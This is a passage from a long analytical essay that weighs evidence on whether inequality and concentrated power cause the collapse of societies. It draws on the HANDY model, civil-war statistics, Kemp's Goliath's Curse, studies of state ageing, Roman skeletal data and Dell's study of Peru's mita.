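In the model, the yearly death rate rises in a straight line from 1 per cent for people who get full subsistence to 7 per cent for people who get nothing. If wealth runs low and everybody's payment falls by half, a commoner has a 4 per cent chance of dying that year. The birth rate is 3 per cent, so the number of commoners shrinks. Each elite still receives five times subsistence, so the number of elites keeps growing by 2 per cent a year. With fewer workers and more heavy consumers, wealth falls further, and eventually the elites starve too.

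Cutting payments cannot restore the balance as long as both classes have the same birth rate. The number of commoners is steady when payments are two-thirds of the normal level, but the number of elites is steady only when payments are one-fifteenth of that level.

The collapse that Motesharrei and colleagues attribute purely to inequality occurs in a more extreme run, in which κ is 100. The society begins with very few elites and extracts resources at a rate it could sustain without them. It seems healthy for about 500 years, until elite consumption drains the store of wealth. The commoners die out, then the elites, and nature recovers. In other runs, societies without elites collapse because they overuse nature, so inequality in this model is sufficient for collapse but not necessary.

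With κ at 10, Motesharrei and colleagues found a stable outcome by setting the birth rate at 6.5 per cent for commoners and 2 per cent for elites. They present this as evidence that limits on inequality and birth rates can prevent collapse. But a population is stable only if deaths match births, so 6.5 per cent of the commoners must die every year. In the model, this happens when commoners live on about a twelfth of subsistence, which is closer to a permanent famine than to a successful policy.

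These results follow from the assumptions that the children of elites are always elites and that κ never changes during a run. A rebellion could enter the model as extra deaths, but it could not make the society more equal. *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies* (Akhavan and Yorke, 2019) examined what causes the collapse. According to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026), Akhavan and Yorke found that letting some elites become commoners can sometimes avert it.

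The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who wrote a standard book on the collapse of complex societies, raised a more basic objection in Discover's *Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped 'Collapse' Study*. He said there was no evidence that elite consumption had caused any ancient society to collapse, and that societies without hierarchies had collapsed as well. He also complained that the paper never defined collapse.

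Motesharrei and colleagues did not fit the equations of their HANDY model to data from any real society. They described the model as a tool for thought experiments that was "not intended to describe actual individual cases", which answers part of Tainter's criticism. But they also claimed that their results agreed with the historical record, and used Easter Island as an example of a society that exhausted its environment. Badoual and colleagues note that recent research has refuted the claim that the island's population collapsed. HANDY is useful for working out how inequality could ruin a society, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

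### What the statistics on civil war show

Civil wars since 1945 are numerous enough for statistical tests, and the most influential early tests found no convincing evidence that more unequal countries had more wars. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), and James Fearon and David Laitin, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), compared countries' Gini coefficients with their records of civil war. They argued that people have grievances almost everywhere, so grievances cannot explain why war breaks out in some places and not in others. They put more weight on the opportunity to rebel, for example where a poor, weak state cannot stop rebels from recruiting and hiding.

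Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, replied that the Gini coefficient measures the wrong inequality. Rebels usually fight as members of a group, so the researchers compared groups. They laid maps of where ethnic groups live over a map of economic output in 1990, which gave an estimate of output per person for each group. Their main measure was

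[ln(g / G)]²,

where g is the group's output per person and G is the average across the country's groups. The measure is zero for a group at the average and is the same for a group with half the average as for one with twice the average. They also recorded whether each group had representatives in the national executive, including senior posts in the army.

They then looked for new conflicts between 1991 and 2005. Groups much poorer or much richer than average were more likely to fight, and so were groups excluded from power. By their main estimate, a group half or twice as rich as average had about 2.3 times the odds of entering a civil war in a given year as a group at the average. Exclusion from power roughly tripled the odds. Each effect remained when the researchers controlled for the other, so political exclusion did not fully explain the link between economic inequality and war.

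Rich groups may rebel as well as poor ones, as Yugoslavia illustrates. In 1990, Slovenes had some of the highest incomes in the country and Kosovo Albanians some of the lowest, and members of both groups fought the government in Belgrade in the following decade. People in a rich region may resent paying for the rest of the country, while people in a poor one may believe that the central government has neglected or exploited them.

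The early results and the later ones can both be correct. My two imaginary countries have the same Gini coefficient, but only one has any inequality between groups, so a study using only the coefficient could not distinguish them. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) makes this argument about the wider literature and adds that common measures of ethnic diversity also miss political exclusion. Income differences among individuals may do little to start a war unless they coincide with a division along which people can organise.

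The evidence for this has clear limits. The full sample contained only 52 outbreaks of conflict. The estimated effect of economic inequality almost tripled when Cederman and colleagues excluded groups of fewer than 500,000 people, whose incomes they could not estimate reliably. The exclusion was reasonable, but it makes the size of the effect uncertain. In some countries, including Myanmar, the official data were too poor to reveal regional differences that certainly existed. Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann (2015) acknowledged in *Triangulating horizontal inequality* that the link remained controversial, partly because inequality between groups is hard to measure.

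The effect of economic inequality appeared only in conflicts over territory, such as wars of secession, and not in wars for control of the central government. This may be because the method relies on groups living in different places. The findings therefore provide little evidence about the revolutions that interest Turchin.

The finding on exclusion is more relevant to the claim about concentrated power. Groups with no share in the executive have few ways to contest what the government does to them, and they fought more often than equally wealthy groups that had a share. Sharing power between groups might therefore prevent some wars without making incomes more equal.

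### Catastrophe as a cause of equality

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that, from the Stone Age to the present, large reductions in inequality have nearly always come from one of four kinds of violent shock: wars that mobilise whole societies, revolutions that transform them, state collapse, and deadly epidemics.

Japan is one of Walter Scheidel's clearest examples of war reducing inequality. The richest 1 per cent received about 20 per cent of all income in 1938 and about 6 per cent in 1945, after years of price controls, heavy taxes, inflation and bombing. Communist revolutionaries in Russia and China reduced inequality more deliberately, by seizing land and businesses and killing or driving out many of the owners. When the western Roman Empire fell, its richest families lost estates scattered across several provinces, because no state remained to protect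 their titles or collect their rents. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, which made labour scarce, so in much of western Europe wages rose and landowners' incomes fell.

Smaller shocks usually had smaller effects or none. Most wars before the twentieth century only moved wealth from the losers to the winners. Scheidel found few cases in which democracy, education, land reform or other peaceful causes had greatly reduced inequality without violence or the threat of it.

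It is hard to infer from history that inequality causes catastrophe, because catastrophes can also reduce inequality. Suppose that catastrophes strike at random, once a century on average, and that inequality rises in every quiet year and falls in every catastrophe. Inequality would then have been rising before almost every catastrophe, although it had caused none of them. The high inequality of 1914, which some economists connect with imperial rivalry, could be partly a result of the long period without a major war to reduce it. To show that inequality has an effect, researchers would need to find that catastrophes come sooner in more unequal societies than in more equal ones that have been at peace for as long.

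Reverse causation can also hide a real effect of inequality on war. If wars make countries more equal, researchers who measure inequality during or after a war may conclude that equal countries are more prone to war. Cederman and colleagues partly guarded against this kind of error by excluding groups that were already fighting in 1990, when the economic data were collected, and their result barely changed.

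Inequality could still be a root cause if it is part of a cycle. Inequality would make a revolution more likely, the revolution would destroy the old fortunes, and new ones would grow until the next revolution. Epidemics fit such a cycle less well, because the plague bacterium would have reached Europe however wealth was distributed.

Such a cycle would make the claim less useful for preventing catastrophes, since reducing inequality is not a practical way to avoid them if only catastrophes reduce it by much. Peaceful reduction is probably more feasible than this implies. Income inequality fell in much of Latin America in the 2000s without war or revolution, although the fall was modest and the region remained very unequal. Policies might also prevent inequality from rising, even where reversing it is impractical.

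Even the Black Death did not make every society more equal. Labour also became scarce in much of eastern Europe, but over the following centuries landlords there used their political power to bind peasants to the land, which left the peasants unable to demand higher wages.

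## Domination and the collapse of states

After the Black Death, landlords in eastern Europe kept their peasants poor by preventing them from leaving. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp argues that states also arose where a few people came to rule others who could not leave, and that their rule then weakened the state until some shock ended it.

### Goliaths and their fuel

Kemp avoids the word "civilisation" because nobody has defined it well and because it flatters societies that practised slavery and human sacrifice. The usual checklists include writing, but the Inca ruled an empire without it. In his interview with The Great Simplification, he said that almost all the first states did share a dominance hierarchy, a ranking that the people at the top enforce with violence.

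A Goliath is a collection of these hierarchies. In the Roman Empire, the emperor stood over his subjects, masters over slaves, men over women and the rich over the poor. Kemp chose the name because most Goliaths began in the Bronze Age, depended on violence and were surprisingly fragile, like the giant soldier in the Bible whom David killed with a sling.

Goliaths grow where three conditions, which Kemp calls Goliath fuel, are present. The first is that people depend on "lootable" resources, which others can easily see, steal and store. Wheat is ideal because it ripens above ground at a predictable time and may keep for decades. Yams and taro are much harder to tax, since they spoil far sooner and have no single, obvious harvest. People in New Guinea took up farming at roughly the same time as the Egyptians, but they grew bananas, yams and taro and never formed a state. In *The Origin of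 the State* (2022), Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali found that hierarchies around the world developed where cereals grew much better than root crops, while the general productivity of the land made little difference.

A small group must also be able to monopolise the best weapons. The first states in the Near East appeared only after people had learned to make bronze axes and swords, which were far more effective than stone or copper ones. The Chumash of California seem to have been fairly equal until they developed ocean-going canoes, which they used to raid other people along the coast. They then acquired a hierarchy with slaves.

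The last condition is "caged land", which people cannot easily leave. Desert surrounded the farmers of the Nile valley, so they could not escape a ruler by moving. In 1970, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro gave a similar explanation of how the first states arose.

Kemp adds that people take advantage of these conditions because they want status. He does not think farming alone leads to domination. In the regions where states first arose, they appeared around 3,000 years after farming intensified, and many farming societies found ways to stop anyone from becoming much richer than the rest.

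The conditions fit some regions better than others. States in Mexico and Central America arose without metal weapons, so rulers there must have monopolised something else, perhaps obsidian. Kemp also cites Mesopotamia as caged land because its name means "between rivers", but people can cross rivers. If researchers decide that land was caged only after finding a state on it, the condition doesn't explain why the state arose. They would have to measure caging independently, as Mayshar and colleagues did with crops.

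### From domination to collapse

A ruler with soldiers and a full granary can use them to demand more grain the next year. Kemp calls institutions that work like this extractive. They make a few families rich, and those families use their wealth to buy offices and avoid taxes, which leaves the state with less money and less trust. As in Turchin's theory, rich families then compete for too few top positions. Rulers may also conquer more territory than they can defend, or exhaust the soil. Eventually a drought or an invasion destroys the state, though it could once have survived the same shock.

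Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* reports on an April 2026 talk in which Kemp said that entrenched inequality is the one feature Goliaths share before they collapse. He called its effect on ordinary people "popular evisceration" and compared it to a modern cost-of-living crisis.

Rome is his clearest example. Conquest brought in so much land, tribute and slave labour that in 167 BCE the Republic stopped collecting its main tax from citizens in Italy. Most of the gains went to the rich, but the arrangement was stable while the gains continued. In the second century CE the empire largely stopped expanding. Its remaining neighbours were either too poor to be worth conquering or, like Persia, too strong. Emperors now had to pay the army from taxes, and they put less and less silver in the coins. By about 270 the main silver coin was less than 5 per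 cent silver.

Roman emperors held enough power that rivals would kill for it. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 rulers died violently, by murder, by suicide or in battle. Each disputed succession could draw troops away from the frontier to fight other Romans.

Meanwhile, the rich became very rich. In a BBC article, reprinted by the Bangladesh Post as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Kemp cites a calculation that the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the way to the greatest inequality theoretically possible. At that maximum, one person would hold all the wealth beyond what everyone else needs to survive.

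The western Roman empire could not recover when the shocks came. Armed groups crossed the Rhine in 406, and in 439 the Vandals took Carthage, which deprived the empire of taxes from the richest western provinces. With less money, the government could keep fewer soldiers, so it lost more provinces and more taxes. In 476 a general deposed the last emperor in Italy.

Domination may have weakened the whole Roman empire, but it doesn't explain why only the western half fell in the fifth century. The eastern half also had an autocrat, slaves, great landowners and murderous successions, yet it lasted for almost another thousand years. Kemp credits its religious unity and its ability to reform and decentralise. Historians also point to geography, since Constantinople had the sea on three sides and enormous walls on the fourth, and the east's richest provinces, Egypt and Syria, were a long way from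 the Danube frontier.

Teotihuacan, an early city near what is now Mexico City, was fairly autocratic at first, and the builders of its great temples buried sacrificed people beneath them. In about the fourth century, someone burned and stripped the temple most closely associated with the city's rulers. Kemp told The Great Simplification that this was probably an internal revolt against inequality and oppression. There are no clear signs of rulers after that, and most people lived in solid apartment compounds of surprisingly similar size.

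Rome and Teotihuacan suggest that an overbearing elite can lead either to the end of a state or to a more equal society that continues in the same place. The evidence from Teotihuacan consists of buildings and bones, with no written account, so nobody knows whether there was a rebellion or, if there was, what the rebels wanted. In about 550 fire destroyed many buildings in the centre of the more equal city, and most of its people eventually left.

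### How many states Kemp studied

Reports of Kemp's work give very different numbers of cases, mostly because they refer to different datasets. He built the largest, Mortality of States (MOROS), with the help of Oscar Rousham.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 440 | States in the full MOROS dataset, from 3100 BCE to 2021 |
| 324 | Pre-modern states from MOROS in the 2023 study of ageing, from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE |
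| 291 | Political units from Seshat, the historical databank, in the same study |
| 59 | Empires in MOROS that covered more than a million square kilometres |

The "over 400 societies" in some accounts of Kemp's book are probably the full dataset. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) says the 324 states cover five millennia, but that is the full dataset's range. Turchin's praise for the book, quoted in Penguin Random House's *Luke Kemp*, mentions "dozens of cases", which may be a better guide to how much evidence supports the causal chain. The large datasets mostly contain dates, so they can show when hundreds of states ended, but the account of extraction, corruption and elite rivalry depends on the smaller number of cases that Kemp describes in detail.

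Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, defines a state as having central institutions that rule the people of a territory and take resources from them by force. This definition suits his view of history but makes the theory harder to test, because if every state in the data extracts resources by force, there are none without extraction to compare them with. Kemp also left out all city-states, some of which had unusually broad participation in government, as well as doubtful cases such as the Indus Valley civilisation, where archaeologists have found large cities but little sign of rulers.

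Not every state in the data collapsed, since an "end" can be a conquest, a coup or the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another. CSER describes a stricter version that counts an end only when a state loses its independence for more than 25 years, but even this version does not distinguish peaceful annexation from the ruin of a country.

### Whether states age

Kemp was one of the researchers who used these data to ask whether old states are more fragile than young ones. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, applied survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study the risk of death. Its central quantity is the hazard at each age:

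hazard at age t = states that end at age t ÷ states still standing at age t.

Dividing by the number of surviving states matters because few states reach the age of 500, so few end at that age even if the risk is high. The table shows two imaginary groups of 1,000 states. In the ageless group, the hazard is always 0.3 per cent a year. In the ageing group, it is 0.1 per cent a year in the first century, 0.3 per cent in the second and 0.4 per cent from then on.

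| Century of life | Ageless: still standing at the start | Ageless: share that end | Ageing: still standing at the start | Ageing: share that end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 26% | 1,000 | 10% |
| Second | 740 | 26% | 905 | 26% |
| Third | 548 | 26% | 670 | 33% |
| Fourth | 406 | 26% | 449 | 33% |

After 400 years, about 300 states remain in each group and the average lifespans are almost the same, so only the pattern of endings shows that one group ages.

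The real states looked like the second group. In both databases the risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. But in humans the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years and keeps rising, so hardly anyone lives past 100. An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman had found no ageing in 42 empires, but it had far fewer cases and stopped at 600 CE. The pattern survived when Scheffer and colleagues excluded dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. They also tried early and late estimates for disputed dates. The Byzantine Empire, for instance, could have ended in 1453, in 1204 or even with its losses to the Caliphate in the seventh century.

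The age at which the risk stops rising need not be the average age at which states end. In the ageing group above, the risk levels off after 200 years, but the average lifespan is about 340. Kemp's own average for states is 326 years. Some headlines have nevertheless presented the 200-year result as an average lifespan, including Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) and Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

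Part of the pattern could come from how historians keep records. A kingdom that fell after five years may never have entered an encyclopaedia of empires, and leaving out such cases would make young states look safer than they were. The later levelling off doesn't necessarily mean that states stop becoming more fragile. If some states are sturdier than others from the beginning, the weak ones fall early, and the measured risk can level off even while each surviving state grows more fragile. This selection cannot explain the earlier rise in risk, because it pushes the measured risk down over time.

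*The vulnerability of aging states* contributes to the argument about root causes mainly by separating a state's resilience from the events that trigger its collapse. It notes that triggers such as conquests, coups, earthquakes and droughts are easy to spot and have received most of the attention. If these struck young and old states equally often, a risk of collapse that rose with age would mean that older states were worse at surviving them.

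The study by Scheffer and colleagues does not show why societies become fragile. They suggest environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions as possible mechanisms, but tested none of them. The last two are central to Kemp's theory, and environmental damage plays a smaller part. In his BBC article, he also suggests other possibilities, including disease in crowded cities, and describes evidence that societies recover more slowly from shocks as a collapse approaches. The Pueblo peoples of the American south-west went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, or one every 195 years on average. Europe's first farmers also went through crises, in cycles of similar length. Those farmers had no states, so at least some of this fragility must have developed without a state.

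Elite rivalry could explain the timing of collapse. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation in which a state falls apart once its elites have filled the available positions. The first states take about 500 years to reach that point. Later ones start with larger populations and take about 200. These results match the historical data, but the simulation assumes the rivalry. Only 30 per cent of the simulated states fall apart from elite rivalry, and growing neighbours annex the rest.

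Annexation complicates Kemp's theory, because domination may help a state resist its neighbours. A ruler who takes more from his subjects can pay for a larger army. Kemp recognises this, reporting that Chinese emperors who extracted less stayed on the throne longer, but also that less extractive states were often weaker and easier to conquer. Low extraction could protect a ruler from rebellion but expose him to invasion, so its effect on how long the state lasted would depend on its neighbours.

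Scheffer told Resource that the form of a state's constitution made very little difference to its chances of survival. This is only weak evidence against the idea that unchecked rulers shorten the lives of their states, because nearly all large pre-modern states were monarchies of some kind, and there were few governments with strong checks to compare them with.

Modern data better support Kemp, who said at Stanford that democracy is what makes societies durable. *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* estimates a median lifetime of 244 years for a full democracy and 69 for a full autocracy. The estimate comes from simulating many regimes with the observed rates of change between types of government. Very few democracies have existed for close to 244 years, so that figure is mostly extrapolation. A regime can also end without the state ending, as when Spain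 became a democracy after Franco's death in 1975. And since rich countries are more likely to be democracies, their wealth may explain part of the difference.

### Unequal settlements often lasted longer

In *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record*, Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of settlements from the last 10,000 years and found that greater inequality was weakly associated with lasting longer. If inequality makes societies fragile, the more unequal settlements should have been shorter-lived.

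They measured inequality by comparing the floor areas of houses. If four of the five houses in a village cover 50 square metres and the fifth covers 200, the Gini coefficient is 0.3. House size is a rough measure of a household's wealth or income, and a worse guide to who made the decisions. It can also miss slaves, who may have slept in their owner's large house.

Lawrence and colleagues measured persistence by how long people continuously occupied each settlement. Regional averages ranged from 14 to 2,177 years, partly because archaeologists can date some places to the year from tree rings and others only to within centuries. The team therefore compared each settlement with the average for its region, so a village that lasted 300 years where the average was 150 would score 2.

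More unequal settlements lasted slightly longer. In a model that controlled for population, age and position in the local hierarchy of settlements, the slope was 0.07 with a P-value of 0.06, narrowly missing the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The slope for a settlement's date relative to the beginning of farming was about fifteen times as large, though that may largely reflect better dating of later sites.

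More unequal towns and cities tended to last longer, and this association became stronger as the system around them grew. Among the smallest settlements, such as villages subordinate to a town, the more unequal ones tended to be shorter-lived.

Lawrence and colleagues conclude that both persistence and inequality increased with a settlement's size and complexity. Large towns had more kinds of workers, which may have helped them to adapt, and they could draw food and taxes from the countryside. Lawrence and colleagues deny that inequality itself made settlements last, because settlements with a wide range of house sizes when measured did not last longer afterwards. Nor did settlements become more unequal simply by lasting, since those already old when measured were no more unequal than young ones.

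The same tests also give Kemp little support. He expects highly unequal settlements to become unstable, but the more unequal settlements were hardly more likely to be abandoned soon. The link with the countryside suggests that a city might have survived a famine by taking grain from its villages while the villages died, which his theory could accommodate. The data contain too few complete networks of towns and villages to tell whether this happened.

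The study covers settlements rather than states, however, so it is a poor test of whether states collapse. People still live in Rome more than 1,500 years after the last western emperor, and Thessaloniki has been Macedonian, Roman, Byzantine, Ottoman and Greek. A state can also survive when people abandon one of its towns. Lawrence and colleagues chose settlements partly because researchers can agree more easily on when people left a site than on when an empire ended.

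Some large cities also lasted a long time with little inequality, including Teotihuacan, Athens, Monte Albán in southern Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley. Lawrence and colleagues take these as signs that institutions could weaken the link between longevity and inequality.

Research on Mexico and Central America before the Spanish conquest supports this. Gary Feinman, one of Lawrence's co-authors, and David Carballo found that cities with more collective government tended to last longer. In these cities, councils or several groups shared power, and archaeologists typically find open plazas and public works instead of grand royal tombs. Carballo, Feinman and Aurelio López Corral found that longer-lived cities also had more shared infrastructure. These are correlations from one region, and prosperity may have made power-sharing easier. But they fit Kemp's emphasis on unchecked power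 better than the housing evidence fits his emphasis on inequality, and a city could evidently have some very large houses without an unchecked ruler.

### Whether collapse made people better off

Subjects of a predatory state may welcome its fall. The Tyee (2025) summarises Kemp's claim that people ate better and grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. If he is right, some events that historians count as catastrophes improved life for most people who lived through them.

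Skeletons are the best evidence of how a state's collapse affected living conditions, because most of the dead left no writing. Leg bones show how tall people were, and adults are shorter if they went hungry or were often ill as children. Many studies have found that people in the western provinces were shorter under Roman rule than after it.

It is harder to say why people grew taller after the fall of Rome. In *Health and Wealth in the Roman Empire* (2019), Willem Jongman and colleagues found that people became shorter as the population grew and taller as it shrank, even though diets had been improving as heights fell. They mostly blame disease, which spread more easily in dense populations with a lot of trade. On this account, heights rose after Rome fell because cities emptied and trade declined, rather than because Roman taxation ended.

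Kemp's account of the beginning of agriculture has a similar problem. He treats women's knee and toe bones, deformed by hours of grinding grain, as a telltale sign that forced labor, once rare, had become more common. But a free family that lived on grain would have had to grind it too.

The surviving skeletons may also be unrepresentative. Roman elites often cremated their dead, whereas later Christians of every class buried theirs. If the rich were taller, the loss of their bones would make Romans look shorter than they were. Jongman and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, but the historian Bret Devereaux considers it a serious possibility.

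A collapse can even raise average adult height if it kills more of the children who would have been short. If half of 100 children would grow to 160 centimetres and half to 170, their average adult height would be 165. But if a famine kills 40 of the shorter group, the 60 survivors will average about 168, although none of them has eaten any better. Researchers who study old bones call this kind of problem the osteological paradox. *Frailty or resilience?* explains that it is hard to infer a population's health from its skeletons because there are hidden differences in how likely people are to die. For example, a child who dies quickly of an infection may leave healthier-looking bones than one who survives years of illness.

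Evidence on lifespan is more mixed than evidence on height. *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)* estimates how many more years a 20-year-old in that city could expect to live.

| Period | Further years of life expected at age 20 |
|---|---|
| Hellenistic | 24.4 |
| Roman | 21.9 |
| Early Byzantine | 20.3 |
| Late Byzantine | 20.9 |
| After Byzantine rule | 12.7 |

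Lifespans fell under Rome, as Kemp might expect, but by far the largest fall came after Byzantine rule ended. The figures come from one city, which can't represent a whole empire, and they leave out children under ten, whose bones rarely survive. They are still a reason not to assume that adults lived longer after an empire ended.

Archaeological finds also suggest that many people's living standards fell. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins argued that even peasants in much of the Roman world had good pottery and tiled roofs, and that these became rare in the west after the empire fell. Regions that had specialised in one product suffered when they could no longer trade it for food, and Kemp accepts that this loss of trade hurt a great many people. Devereaux wrote in 2022, before *Goliath's Curse* appeared, that a collapse could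 plausibly be beneficial in principle, but that most of the archaeological evidence on Rome contradicted the idea.

Other specialists have praised the book as a whole. Walter Scheidel, who has argued that state collapse reduces inequality, calls it the book he had always hoped someone would write, in a comment quoted in Penguin's *Luke Kemp*. Publishers choose such comments to sell books, so the praise is little help with disputed points like this one.

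The disagreement is partly about whose welfare to count. If a plague and a civil war kill a third of the population, the survivors may each have more land, eat more meat and pay less rent. Average welfare among the living would then improve, even though a total that included the dead would probably be disastrous. Slaves who gained their freedom might have thought it worth the loss of imported pottery, but archaeologists rarely know whether a skeleton belonged to a slave. Kemp is aware that 99.99 per cent of the people of these millennia are missing from the historical record, which is a reason for caution about both his conclusion and the older view that collapse was always terrible.

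Kemp doesn't expect a modern collapse to help anyone much. When early states failed, most of their subjects already grew their own food, and some could return to herding or foraging. Most people in rich countries today have never farmed, and depend on electricity, fuel and medicines from suppliers in many other countries. When floods closed factories in Thailand in 2011, computer makers around the world ran short of hard drives. A shock to several large economies at once could cut off supplies of far more important goods.

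A nuclear state that broke up would also leave behind warheads, which are more dangerous than the swords of soldiers in a fallen Roman province. Climate change would make farming harder for the survivors. Kemp fears that a new Goliath might then rise, and in his account such a rise has usually been bloodier than the fall of the old Goliath.

The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 is a partial test of these fears. It left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, but the three smaller states had given theirs up by the end of 1996 and nobody used one. However, life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, even though an oppressive state had ended. The end of the state was only part of the reason, as the causes also included heavy drinking and a badly managed change of economic system.

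When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the rest of the world was still functioning and could buy Russian oil, lend money and help secure the warheads. Scheffer suggested to Resource that international economic ties may make modern states more stable than ancient ones. Those ties help as long as most countries are stable enough to support the others. If many failed at once, the same ties could spread the damage, and earlier collapses are no guide to how that would end.

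## Slow catastrophes: extraction, climate change and disease

Many slow catastrophes have no event that historians can date. For example, solvent from a factory can seep into a town's wells, and people fall ill twenty years later without learning why. Some writers argue that this kind of harm depends on power even more than war or famine does, because the people who could stop it keep profiting from it, while the people it hurts have no say.

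### Harm that few people see as violence

In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, the literary scholar Rob Nixon (2011) used the term "slow violence" for delayed destruction that spreads over wide areas and that people rarely see as violence. *Rob Nixon*, a summary from the Norwegian university HVL, traces the idea to Johan Galtung's "structural violence", harm that comes from unequal power rather than from any one person. A disaster can be both fast and slow. The gas leak at the Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the pollution will affect residents for decades.

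Nixon's book opens with a 1991 World Bank memo that recommended moving polluting industries to the poorest countries. Lawrence Summers, then the bank's chief economist, signed it and later described the recommendation as ironic. Nixon takes the reasoning seriously because exporting waste would have benefited rich countries' economies and spared their environmentalists the sight of it. The memo treated Africans as having no part in the decision.

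The United States administered the Marshall Islands and carried out 67 nuclear tests there. The islanders could not vote in American elections, so in 1954 they petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, but the tests continued until 1958. Nixon reports that in the 1980s, long after most Americans had forgotten the tests, women there were still giving birth to babies without eyes or limbs.

Nixon also gives reasons for slow violence that have little to do with concentrated power. Newspaper and television journalists prefer to cover spectacular events. Politicians who prevent a harm decades away get no credit before the next election. Many voters regard the environment as important but not urgent.

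The inequality used earlier for famine, i × r × v > c, illustrates how much this matters. Suppose that the public has a 0.8 chance of learning about a famine in time and would then have a 0.5 chance of removing the ruler, who values office at 100. The ruler's expected loss from doing nothing is 40, far more than the 10 that relief would cost. For a poison that kills people in twenty years, the public might have a 0.2 chance of making the connection in time and then a 0.1 chance of removing the person responsible, who has probably retired. The expected loss from doing nothing is then only 2, even for an elected leader. If these invented numbers are at all realistic, democracies should handle slow harm less well than famine.

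Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, describe how humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without any spectacular hazard. They add a third factor to the disaster researchers' formula:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

Exposure means the points where a hazard and a vulnerability meet. A town with weak buildings is vulnerable to earthquakes, but it is exposed only if it stands in an earthquake zone. Overfishing and deforestation may hurt few people at first, but they can increase exposure by damaging the natural systems on which everyone depends.

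Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how people create them. Some come from omission, such as the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes. Others come from negligence, as when farmers everywhere plant the same few crop varieties, which one disease could destroy. A few are intentional, such as keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false. Only intentional vulnerabilities require somebody to knowingly accept the danger, so a society could decline slowly without any powerful group wanting the conditions that caused it. Evidence that power matters has to come from cases where somebody clearly gained, the victims could not refuse, and researchers can measure the damage.

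### Forced labour in Peru

The best-measured case is the mita, a system of forced labour in Spain's South American colonies. Free workers had mined the silver at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, in the 1550s, but epidemics then made labour scarce and wages rose. The Spanish authorities responded with force, as landlords in eastern Europe had after the Black Death. From 1573 Spain required more than 200 indigenous communities to send one-seventh of their adult men at a time to the silver mines or to the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Some men travelled 1,000 kilometres each way, for wages well below subsistence. Spain abolished the system in 1812, when the silver had run out.

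Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, asked whether the mita, which conscripted men to work in mines, still affected living standards two centuries after it ended. Dell compared districts just inside the boundary of the conscripted area, where every community had to send the same share of its men, with districts just outside, where none had to. Comparing all mita districts with the rest of Peru would have been misleading, because the authorities chose highland districts near the mines, which might have been poor anyway.

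She used only a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where elevation and ethnic composition were much the same on both sides. Records from 1572, the year before the mita began, show that officials had set similar taxes on both sides after assessing what people could pay. Without the mita, living standards would therefore probably have changed only gradually across the map. Her method, regression discontinuity, looks for a sudden jump at the line. In simplified form, the equation is

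ln(consumption) = α + γ × mita + f(location) + other controls.

The variable "mita" is 1 inside the boundary and 0 outside it, f(location) accounts for gradual changes across the map, and γ measures the jump at the boundary. One of Dell's estimates of γ is −0.277, which means that households inside the boundary consumed about 24 per cent less than similar households outside (e^−0.277 ≈ 0.76).

In her main estimates, consumption in 2001 was around 25 per cent lower in the former mita districts. Stunted growth among children aged six to nine was about 6 percentage points more common there in 2005, in a region where some 40 per cent of children were stunted.

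The result for children is more secure than the one for consumption. It comes from the heights of about 100,000 schoolchildren within 50 kilometres of the boundary, whereas the consumption survey covered only about a quarter of the districts. When Dell used the most flexible controls for location, the consumption gap stayed large but was no longer statistically significant. Recent migration explains little of the gap, but many people seem to have fled the mita while it was in force. If the strongest or most skilled left, some of the difference may reflect who stayed behind.

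Both sides of the boundary were also under Spanish rule, so the comparison measures only what the mita added and leaves out the damage conquest did everywhere.

Dell traces part of the gap to land ownership. The Crown did not want large landowners competing for its conscripts, so it kept their estates, or haciendas, out of most mita districts and left the land in communal ownership. Peru abolished communal ownership soon after independence but gave peasants no titles they could enforce. Outsiders took much of their land through legal tricks and violence, and many peasants rebelled in the 1910s and 1920s. Outside the boundary, established landowners had secure property and successfully lobbied for roads, which stayed in use after the government broke up the haciendas. In 2004, paved roads reached 40 per cent of districts outside the boundary, but only 18 per cent of the former mita districts.

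The mita's conscription ended, but insecure land rights and poor roads kept people poor. This resembles Link and Phelan's account of disease, in which new mechanisms replace old ones. The mita may also have contributed to social unrest. *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies* (Agüero and Campanario, 2023) cites research that found more unrest in mita areas in the late eighteenth century and again from the 1980s.

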